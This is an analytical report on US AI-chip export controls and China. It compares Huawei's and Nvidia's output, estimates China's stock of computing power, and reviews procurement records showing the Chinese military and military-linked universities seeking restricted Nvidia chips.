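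McGuire replies that Chinese demand for AI chips far exceeds what Huawei can make. If Huawei sells every chip it produces, Nvidia's sales would add to China's computing power without taking many customers from Huawei. The rise in the prices of Huawei's Ascend chips during 2026 supports him. More Nvidia chips would probably still lower those prices, leaving Huawei less profit to invest, and would weaken its customers' incentive to improve its software. Selling Nvidia chips to China could therefore slow Huawei somewhat, but only by giving Chinese AI developers more computing power right away.

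The Chinese government's limits on Nvidia purchases are another obstacle to Nvidia's plan, because American chips can't keep China dependent if its government won't let most of them in. In December 2025 McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", but its continued limits on the much better H200 look more like a policy of protecting Chinese chipmakers.

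Critics of the controls can answer that Beijing became so confident only because the controls had given Chinese chips a market. Shivakumar and colleagues point out that the government had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results because foreign ones were better. Their argument is plausible, but lifting the controls would not necessarily reverse the change. YMTC began replacing American technology because it feared future restrictions, and Washington cannot credibly promise never to impose them again.

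Allen thinks no American policy would now persuade China to stop pursuing self-sufficiency. He also points to industries in which the United States imposed no controls. China came to dominate both solar cells and the machines that make them, and suppliers that grew by serving Tesla's Shanghai factory now also serve its Chinese competitors. These cases show that access to foreign customers and technology can also speed up Chinese competitors, but chips are much harder to make than solar cells, so free trade in chips might not have had the same effect.

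### Costs to American companies

Lost sales could indirectly help Chinese competitors by weakening American companies' research. Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire. It assumed no sales of data-centre computing products there when it forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

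If China still provided a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue on top of its present sales elsewhere, the company's revenue would be about $27 billion a quarter higher. The real loss is smaller, because Nvidia can barely meet demand from other customers and could not have made all the extra chips. It made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), so a lack of money is probably not holding back its research.

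Toolmakers are more exposed. The three largest American toolmakers increased their sales faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024, helped by stockpiling. But companies told CSIS researchers in 2025 that these sales would have grown much faster if Chinese customers had not been replacing American equipment.

The controls also encouraged American toolmakers to produce abroad. Allen found that the three companies' sales in China were 1.6 times total US exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. American factories and workers therefore bore some of the cost even while the companies' sales were growing.

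*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) models a complete break in the chip trade between the United States and China, a much more drastic step than the present controls. In the model, American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Chinese firms would gain only $9 billion, compared with $21 billion for South Korean firms and $15 billion for European ones. Most of the lost sales would go to suppliers in other countries, so the break would do little to build up Chinese firms.

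## How large the gap in computing power is

By early 2026 Chinese companies could use computing power equal to roughly 2.8 million H100s, about a seventh of the world's total. China's share of new production is much smaller. The AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. China's share of existing chips is higher because Chinese companies have bought, smuggled and rented foreign chips for years.

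### The stock of chips

ChinaTalk reaches its total by adding up four channels:

| Channel | H100e | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

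Huawei accounts for about 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese designers, including many chips built with TSMC dies and Korean memory.

ChinaTalk's overall range adds the four lower ends together and the four upper ends together. That would make it too wide if the errors were independent, because four estimates would rarely all be far too high at once. But the range for rented chips is probably too narrow. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only place Chinese rentals between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is the most that could be available after American laboratories have rented their share, so the true number is probably far below that.

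Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a much smaller share, putting Chinese companies at "just over 5%" of global AI computing power at the end of 2025. It counts only chips that Chinese companies own, and only those from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's figures give nearly the same answer when cut down to the same categories:

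| What is counted | H100e | Share of 20 million worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6 per cent |
| Plus other Chinese designers | 1.37 million | 7 per cent |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9 per cent |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14 per cent |

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, that uses customs records to work out where chips ended up. It puts the United States' share of the AI computing power sold since 2022 at 72 per cent and China's at about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself. China's share is close to the 9 per cent in the table for chips inside China.

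Chinese developers can train models on rented chips, so 14 per cent is the best guide to how much computing power they could use before November 2026. But 9 or 10 per cent is a better guide to how much they can count on, because Washington can cut off access to rented chips.

The gap is wider at the largest single sites, where developers can use the most chips for one training run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from satellite images, that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 H100e in August 2026 and will have 141,000 in early 2028. It now has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

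### Counting the work instead of the chips

ChinaTalk also published a second estimate, by a different writer, based on the work Chinese AI systems do. The two writers compared results only after finishing. The second calculation has four steps:

1. Running finished models keeps about 237,000 H100e busy at any moment. Business customers account for about 50,000 of this. Surveillance, industrial and "military-adjacent" systems account for another 45,000, the number in which the writer has least confidence.
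2. The chips that serve users are busy about 55 per cent of the time, so this work needs 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip is available for about 2,336 hours a year, which adds 128,000 H100e and brings the total to roughly 558,000.
4. Only about 20 per cent of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, because others are in transit, being installed or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

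The match with the first estimate is partly luck, because this method allows for idle chips twice. The 20 per cent in the last step is the share of all chips working at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips idle at that moment. Only about 271,000 H100e are working, of which 237,000 are serving users and 34,000, averaged over the year, are training models. Dividing 271,000 by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

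The 20 per cent figure is also a guess. Under ChinaTalk's method, 30 per cent would give 1.9 million H100e and 10 per cent would give 5.6 million. The estimate based on counting chips is stronger than the one based on computing work, which does little to confirm it.

### The Chinese government's total

Official Chinese figures give computing power in exaflops (10¹⁸ operations per second). China had 788 exaflops of AI computing power in June 2025, measured in 16-bit operations, according to conference data reported in *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). An H100 performs about 989 trillion such operations per second, so this is equivalent to about 800,000 H100s.

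A later speech on the website of China's National Data Administration gives a figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. If that counts 16-bit operations, it would equal 1.6 million H100 equivalents, not far below the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply for chips inside China.

However, China would have had to double its computing power in six months, and IDC had expected only 1,037 exaflops by the end of the year. The speech may have counted 8-bit operations, which many AI chips perform twice as fast. If so, the total would still be about 800,000 H100e. The official figures are consistent with an estimate of one to two million H100e inside China, but they aren't enough to confirm it.

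### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Converted into H100e, they come to:

| Chip | Units | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 160,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. It makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is more than six times as fast, so its chips provide about 26 times as much computing power in total, which Epoch AI rounds to 25.

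Epoch AI also gives a ratio of nearly 200, which covers only the Huawei chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). There are 240,000 of these, all 950DTs, and together they provide about 120,000 H100e. But this calculation also leaves out the 950PR, whose slower memory probably comes from Chinese factories too. Adding it gives a better idea of what Huawei could make without foreign memory:

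| Huawei chips counted | H100e | Nvidia's output as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| All | 880,000 | 26 |
| Those with Chinese memory of any kind | 500,000 | 46 |
| Those with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | about 190 |

All three ratios probably understate Nvidia's lead, because no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. Without the 240,000 chips that were supposed to use Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's total would fall to about 760,000 H100e, and Nvidia's output would be 30 times as large.

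Other estimates differ mainly in how many chips they expect Huawei to make. In December 2025 McGuire modelled a middle case and a high case. Feith (2026) cites an IFP estimate in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee. The estimate measures output in Nvidia B300 equivalents and compares Huawei with the whole United States.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | Share |
|---|---|---|
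| McGuire, middle case | 1 million chips | about 2 per cent of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million chips | about 4 per cent of Nvidia's |
| IFP, cited by Feith | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | 1 to 2 per cent of US output |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's |

A B300 equals between 2.5 and 3.4 H100s, depending on the length of the numbers it processes, so even IFP's upper figure is at most about 540,000 H100e. McGuire, Feith and IFP all favour strict controls, so they have a reason to stress Huawei's weakness. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is higher than most of theirs, but Huawei's share still reaches only 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

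Broadcom, another American supplier, shipped Google AI chips equivalent to about 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei is expected to make all year.

China's share of the world's stock of computing power is likely to shrink. Chinese designers should add about 1.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2026, while Nvidia and Google together add at least 26 million. Unless smuggling or legal imports make up the difference, the share inside China will fall from about 9 per cent to about 6 per cent.

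### Forecasts

If Huawei depends entirely on Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to narrow from nearly 200 times in 2026 to about 100 times in 2028. The present gap is much smaller, at about 26 times, because most of Huawei's chips in 2026 use stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory. Huawei could therefore fall further behind even as Chinese memory production grows quickly, though it could limit the gap by making more chips like the 950PR.

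McGuire expected Huawei's output to fall to 1 or 2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2027. He calculated that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's that year.

Renting chips overseas had been China's best prospect for gaining computing power. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports an IFP projection, made before the November 2026 rule, that the computing power available to Chinese companies in overseas data centres would grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The expected increase is about twice Huawei's output for 2026. If the US refuses most licences, the rule could deprive Chinese developers of more computing power in 2027 than Huawei can supply.

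### What H100e leaves out

H100e doesn't account for memory, so it understates how well Huawei's chips run models. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's 2026 chips equal about 1.15 million H100s and Nvidia's equal about 20 million, which makes Nvidia's total about 18 times Huawei's instead of 26 times. If only Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM are counted, the ratio is 71 instead of nearly 200.

Tests and models of real workloads also show a large gap. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham 2026) estimates that Nvidia's GB300, which is built around the B300, is about three times as fast as a 950DT at serving users and eight to ten times as fast in training. The gap of five to seven times per chip, measured in H100e, therefore understates Nvidia's advantage in training and overstates it in running models.

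The measure may also understate how fast American capacity is growing. Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Much of the difference comes from the newest chips, which Chinese companies cannot legally buy.

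Estimates of the stock also wrongly treat every chip sold as in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts most chips when the seller records the revenue, which can be weeks or months before a data centre switches them on. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have failed.

### How much of the gap the controls caused

The controls explain most of the gap between what Huawei and Nvidia can produce, because they keep Huawei from using TSMC's factories or buying Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The October 2022 rule introduced neither restriction, so it caused only part of the gap.

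Estimating how much computing power Chinese companies would have had without the controls is harder. One benchmark is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, which was 20 to 25 per cent. If China had held a similar share of the world's AI computing power, it would have had 4 to 5 million H100e by early 2026 instead of about 2.8 million. On that assumption, the controls reduced China's computing power by 30 to 45 per cent. Even with that share, China would have had only a third to a quarter as much as American companies and their other customers.

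China might not have kept that share, though, because American companies' spending grew so quickly. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, cites Bloomberg estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion. Bank of America put the Chinese figure at up to $98 billion, which is still little more than a quarter of the American total.

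McGuire argues that Chinese companies spend little mainly because they can't get the chips. That is probably part of the reason, but they also earn much less from AI. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies have about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. More chips would let them serve more customers, so the chip shortage partly explains their low revenue.

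Chinese buyers would also have faced a worldwide shortage. CNAS (2026) found that chip production had come to limit the growth of AI computing, so China would have had to outbid American companies for many of its chips. Each chip it won from them would have narrowed the gap by adding to China's computing power and reducing what American companies could add to theirs.

Beijing's own decisions account for part of the gap in 2026. McGuire warned that sales of 3 million H200s that year would give China more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. But only tens of thousands seem to have reached the mainland, partly because Beijing withheld approval. If the 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong exist, letting them into the mainland would add computing power equal to two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

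### Training compute and the lag in models

Chinese developers train their leading models with far less computing power than American developers use for their largest. According to Luong, the largest known American training run of 2025, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 33 times as many as the largest known Chinese run that year, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which took 1.5 × 10²⁵. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model of 2026 from the start-up Moonshot AI, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵, still only a twentieth of Grok 4's total. This estimate is rough because Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used to train the model.

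Chinese models lag American ones by much less than these figures suggest. McGuire reports that the computing power used for leading training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a 33-fold difference amounts to about two and a half years. But Parekh (2026), in the late-November newsletter essay *AI*, reports that Chinese models had been running only three to six months behind the best American ones. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) even rated China at parity with the advanced democracies in AI models, though it rated the democracies dominant in chips and cloud computing.

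Chinese-made chips can now handle large training runs. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them and says the run never had to return to an earlier saved version. DeepSeek's failed run of 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting barrier. Cunningham calculates that the LongCat run took about 10²⁵ operations and roughly 33 days, probably on chips similar to Huawei's older 910B. LongCat performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models.

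Cunningham estimates that a cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could train a model of Kimi K3's size in about 49 days, compared with about five days for the same number of GB300s. That delay is tolerable, but the final run may use only a fifth or less of the computing power that goes into developing a model, because researchers first have to test designs and data on smaller models. A laboratory short of chips can run fewer of these tests and must also divide its chips between research and paying customers.

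### How efficiency and distillation make up for fewer chips

More efficient design partly explains the short lag. LongCat has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only about 48 billion for each token, so training takes about 3% of the arithmetic it would if every weight were active. DeepSeek helped popularize this kind of design, called mixture-of-experts. Luong thinks the shortage of computing power pushed Chinese laboratories towards these methods, though strong research and state support also helped.

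More efficient methods improve Chinese models more than they narrow the gap with American laboratories, which can use the same methods on many times as many chips. Chinese developers usually publish their methods, and Luong notes that mixture-of-experts designs are now standard in leading models everywhere.

Chinese laboratories also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This saves computing power because the stronger model's developer has already done much of the trial and error. Feith says Chinese laboratories distil American models on a large scale and calls it theft. Nobody has measured how much of their progress comes from distillation. It works best for catching up, since a laboratory needs a better model to copy.

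### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

Chinese AI companies have complained about a lack of chips for years. In a transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, leaked that July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, names computing power as the only thing keeping China's best laboratories from catching their American rivals, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). According to the transcript, DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's.

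The transcript is probably genuine. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, called the comments "widely attributed" to Liang and reported that DeepSeek suspended a fundraising round days after they spread. A founder seeking money has a reason to blame chips for his company's lag, but he also has a reason to reassure investors, which makes it awkward to admit a shortage that money can't easily fix.

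The complaints became more specific after the November 2026 rule on rented chips. According to Kok and colleagues, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access to computing power could delay a future model and that "it sets everyone back in China". Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are more exposed because they own few chips and may have to rent from larger rivals.

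The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported the same month that American AI companies and the US government are also trying to stop distillation. Chinese developers could therefore lose both rented chips and distillation, which helps them manage with fewer chips. Parekh expects the American lead to grow to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives the same figure as an upper limit. Both forecasts depend on models that have not yet been trained.

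## How the Chinese military obtains restricted chips

Units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the universities that do research for it, mostly look for American AI chips on China's commercial market. They usually ask for one or a few servers at a time, and Chinese resellers bid to supply them. Some rent computing time instead. The quantities in published records are tiny compared with China's total computing power, and the records seldom prove that any chips arrived. Nvidia denies that the Chinese military relies on its products.

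### Before the controls

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched about 66,000 PLA purchase records from 2020 for their 2022 report, *Silicon Twist*. They examined 24 contracts from PLA units and state-owned defence companies and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by Nvidia, Intel, Microsemi or Xilinx (now part of AMD). They also looked for orders of high-end AI chips designed in China and found none.

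Probably none of these sales needed an export licence. All the chips came through seven Chinese intermediaries, none of which was on a US blacklist. The American rule on military buyers did not cover chips made abroad and shipped from outside the United States, even if an American company had designed them. CSET concluded that controls aimed at particular buyers would not work well and recommended controls based on a chip's technical features. BIS took that approach in October 2022.

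### What military units have asked for since

The broadest later evidence comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises its analysis of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific model of AI chip, including these four from Nvidia:

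| Chip | Records naming it | Unlicensed sales to China ended |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | October 2023 |

These figures count documents, not chips, and not all of the documents are evidence of illegal trade. Some of the A100 records date from before the ban, and WireScreen dates the 70 A800 records to the year when Nvidia could still sell that chip in China. The H100 records are stronger evidence of demand for restricted chips, because Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, just as the restrictions began.

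The buyers of restricted chips include the Rocket Force, the Air Force, the Joint Logistics Support Force and the equipment arm of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), the largest buyer among the service branches was the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and reconnaissance. In January 2024, one of its units in Beijing asked for four servers with Nvidia A100 chips that could run a password-cracking program.

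The largest contract WireScreen found is for a cluster of 474 servers, worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million). The National University of Defense Technology awarded it to Digital China, a listed distributor. Even if the university had spent the whole sum on H100s at about $30,000 each, it would have bought only about 1,800.

The controls caused difficulties for the military. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a blacklisted research institute of the Cyberspace Force, failed to complete some purchases of American AI hardware after 2022 and had to advertise them again in a different form. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen study, told The New York Times that the military took about a year to adapt. It lowered some of its technical requirements, found new kinds of suppliers and made its role harder to see.

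*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 CSET article by McFaul and Bresnick, counts hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for electromagnetic and infrared modelling, and another request in July 2025 was for a server with H20s to run simulations. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) describes two notices from the Central Military Commission's logistics department, one in July 2024 for servers with four H100s and one in January 2025 that included a single server with eight.

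Requests for eight chips are common because manufacturers usually put eight in a server, which is enough for many tasks. Three PLA requests were for at least eight H20s to run DeepSeek's R1 model, according to Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*. R1 has 671 billion weights, which need 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Eight H20s have 96 gigabytes each, or 768 in total, so they can hold the model and some data about users' conversations.

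### Universities that work with the military

The Seven Sons of National Defense, seven Chinese universities with especially close ties to the arms industry, are all on the Entity List. At two of them, Northwestern Polytechnical University and Beihang University, about a quarter of the graduates who found jobs in 2019 went to defense contractors, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*.

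In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs With Ties to Military* reported that at least seven universities that support the armed forces or the defence industry, including Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, were seeking access to H200s. It also reported that more than 25 universities and laboratories with military ties were using or seeking older Nvidia chips. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained H200s, and it found no evidence that export controls had failed in any particular case.

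Northwestern Polytechnical's management school bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), according to the Reuters report *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). That is about $61,500 a chip, roughly double the $30,000 or so an H200 might cost elsewhere. Beihang bought four A800s in April. The Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the seven, bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*.

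Buyers' links to the military are often weak. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) gives examples from the research behind its count of 56 restricted chips. A state telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a "communications management platform". Shanghai Maritime University, which has supplied a state shipbuilder's design institute, sought two A800s for the remote control of a container terminal. Both projects may be civilian, as they appear, but a university that owns a server can later use it for other work without outsiders knowing.

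A blacklisted university can also buy some Nvidia products legally. According to The Wire China, Chinese companies may sell it products made outside the United States if these fall below the performance limits and contain few enough controlled parts. The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's about 120 Chinese partner companies had won contracts from blacklisted or military-linked buyers since 2022. Not all of those contracts involved Nvidia products, and Nvidia said that joining its partner network doesn't entitle a company to its products.

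### Renting computing time

Some military buyers rent time on AI chips instead of buying them. The Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a contract for this, worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million), to Paratera, a Chinese company that rents out computing power. The chips stay in a commercial data centre in China, and the military sends its work there.

Other contracts indicate roughly how much computing 20 million yuan buys. In January 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school rented two servers with eight H200s each for seven months, at about 441,000 yuan per server, or roughly 11 yuan per chip per hour. A 2026 contract for another university lists H800s at 10 yuan an hour. At that price, 20 million yuan would buy 2 million hours, or about 230 chips running non-stop for a year. Training the model with 100 billion weights in the earlier example would take about twice as much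 computing.

Renting is also cheap for a short project. A server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan in mainland China in late 2025, more than four times what the cybersecurity school paid for seven months. Another institute at the same university spent 375,000 yuan in April on computing services that required at least 24 A100s, to simulate structures and fluid flow.

BIS only began to allow licensed sales of H200s in January, so the H200s rented under that month's contracts were probably either smuggled into China or in a data centre abroad. Baptista found little in the records about where the servers were.

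PLA units have also published requests to rent computing time. In July 2024, one asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. A core-hour is one hour's use of a single processor core, so it is unclear how much time on AI chips the unit wanted. But McFaul and Bresnick find far more requests to buy chips than to rent them.

Border controls can't stop anyone from renting chips that are already in China, and the limits on remote use that come with licensed H200s don't apply to smuggled chips.

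### What procurement records can prove

A purchase can leave three kinds of record: a notice of intent to buy, a request for bids, and an award to a supplier. None of them proves that the chips were delivered, because the buyer may cancel or the supplier may promise chips it can't get.

The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out that the records do not show whether restricted items reached the military. WireScreen's announcement therefore goes too far in saying that the PLA "has been acquiring" Nvidia's chips, as does Costello's statement to The New York Times that the data showed this "directly and irrefutably". For example, a supplier called Sitonholy won a contract in 2022 to provide data-processing accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit, but the records do not show whether it fulfilled the contract. The Commerce Department blacklisted Sitonholy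 in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation.

Awards are still much better evidence than requests. According to Baptista, Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before announcing the winner. With this many awards over several years, it would be surprising if none had led to a delivery. Bloomberg also found that some blacklisted institutions say on their websites that they use older Nvidia chips. The evidence is therefore stronger for universities than for military units, for which more of the published cases are only requests.

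The public records are also incomplete. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. These include no classified documents or major weapons systems, and many are for small sums that suggest experiments. The PLA published the requests partly to attract companies that had not worked with it before. Projects for established defence contractors, which could be the largest, may never be made public.

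The public record of PLA purchasing also changes. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer available online, and official data sometimes conceal the buyer's name. A fall in published requests for Nvidia chips could mean that the PLA had switched to Huawei or only that it had stopped publishing its requests. The difference between the 97 chips in 2020 and the hundreds of records in WireScreen's study doesn't measure growth either, because the two studies covered different periods and counted different things.

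### Small quantities and why they are hard to stop

McFaul and Bresnick say their documents cannot show how many American chips the PLA uses. A deliberately generous estimate is about 4,200 H100e. It assumes that each of the 322 records naming an A100, A800, H100 or H800 led to the delivery of two eight-chip servers, or about 5,200 chips in total. Those chips would equal about 2,400 H100e, because most would be the slower A100s and A800s. The estimate also counts the National University of Defense Technology's cluster as 1,800 H100e.

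China has about 1.8 million H100e inside its borders, so this would be roughly 0.2 per cent of that total. If secret purchases made the true figure ten times as large, it would still be 2 to 3 per cent.

The military can keep finding chips because these quantities are so small. Chinese companies legally bought about 319,000 A100s and A800s before the rules stopped those sales. The calculation above puts the military's share at about 4,000, little more than 1 per cent. Resellers could supply that many from second-hand servers without smuggling anything. Stopping all smuggling would have made H100s and H200s much harder to find, but would have left these older chips in circulation.

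Newer chips are scarcer, but a buyer who needs only eight can turn to smugglers, who have probably moved the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100s. American investigators are most likely to notice large shipments on their way to China, and are unlikely to trace a single server between Chinese resellers because they can't inspect premises in China without Beijing's permission.

BIS can add some of the PLA's suppliers to the Entity List, but the PLA can buy from others. WireScreen mapped 374 firms connected to its cases, from large public companies to firms with one employee. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* classed nearly three-quarters of 338 suppliers of AI-related goods and services to the PLA as "nontraditional", meaning they came from outside the established defence industry.

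The controls affect large orders more than small ones, so they constrain China's big AI companies far more than they do a typical PLA buyer. An AI laboratory that wants 50,000 matching chips in one building must find a supplier with access to Nvidia's current production, and many people will notice. A PLA unit that wants eight chips can pay twice the normal price, wait a few months or accept an older model.

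### Whether the PLA relies on American chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in July 2025 that the US government need not worry about the Chinese military using Nvidia's chips. "They simply can't rely on it," he said of American technology, because access could end at any time (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's Huang Says China's Military Unlikely to Use US AI Chips* (2025)). He added that China already had plenty of computing capacity in supercomputers its own engineers had built (Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*).

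After the WireScreen study, an Nvidia spokesman called it "silly" to think the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" (AI chips). He said China had enough domestic chips for all its military uses, "with millions to spare". He also argued that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested.

Good evidence suggests that the PLA is moving to Chinese hardware. Many of the requests that McFaul and Bresnick studied require domestic technology. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes 100 Trust, a private company that builds computing systems mainly around Huawei's processors and Ascend chips. It has won AI hardware contracts worth tens of millions of yuan from the PLA and other defence organisations. CSET found no orders for Chinese AI chips in 2020, so this is a considerable change.

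Nvidia's figures are less convincing. "A few dozen" is well below what the records suggest. If only a tenth of the 322 records each led to the delivery of one eight-chip server, the PLA and its research institutions would have received more than 250 chips. The comparison with 100,000 chips applies to companies that train and serve the most advanced models. A military unit can adapt a model that a civilian laboratory has already trained, which takes far fewer chips. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said that one eight-chip server was enough to adapt a leading open Chinese model for military use, and that the work would run much faster on H200s than on Chinese chips.

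If Huawei meets expectations for 2026, China will have millions of domestic AI chips but few to spare, since its AI companies complain of shortages and Huawei has been raising prices. The PLA needs so few chips that the government could probably supply it from Huawei's output without much effect on other buyers.

Military buyers keep asking for Nvidia's chips by name, most likely for convenience. Much existing research software runs on Nvidia's chips without changes, and moving it to Huawei's takes time and skilled programmers. The New York Times raises the possibility that some units instead want the chips to look for weaknesses or copy the design.

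Costello and CSET have shown that many parts of the Chinese military want American chips and have probably obtained some, which contradicts Huang's prediction that the military would avoid them. But they have not shown that the PLA would have to abandon any important project without these chips. Huang's argument about the risk of being cut off applies best to weapons and command systems that must work for decades, and much less to a laboratory that needs a server for one study. Most of the published requests with a known purpose are for research, simulation or experiments with AI models, where losing access to American chips would be more of a nuisance than a danger.

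## Whether less computing power weakens Chinese military AI

The controls probably have little effect on most of the AI the PLA has publicly asked for, because those systems need only a few chips. The controls are more likely to slow the military indirectly, by slowing the civilian laboratories whose models it adapts. Nobody has shown how much either effect would matter in a war.

### How much computing power each use needs

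| Military use | Rough need | Effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets on board a drone or missile | One small chip | Very little |
| Running a language model for one unit | 8 to 16 AI chips | Higher prices and delays |
| Large simulations of warheads or airflow | Hundreds or thousands of chips | Some, if Chinese processors fall short |
| Training a leading AI model | Tens of thousands of AI chips | Strong |

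A drone that recognises targets has to process video on board. An image-recognition model of moderate size takes about 100 billion operations per image, so at 30 images a second it needs 3 trillion operations per second. With 8-bit numbers, that is a total processing performance (TPP) of 24, far below the lowest limit for data-centre chips, which is 1,600. SMIC already makes phone chips powerful enough for this work, and BIS has no practical way to keep such weak chips from a drone maker.

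Chips alone don't guarantee useful autonomy. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes several Chinese military drones and other unmanned systems advertised as using AI. Most still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, steer them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

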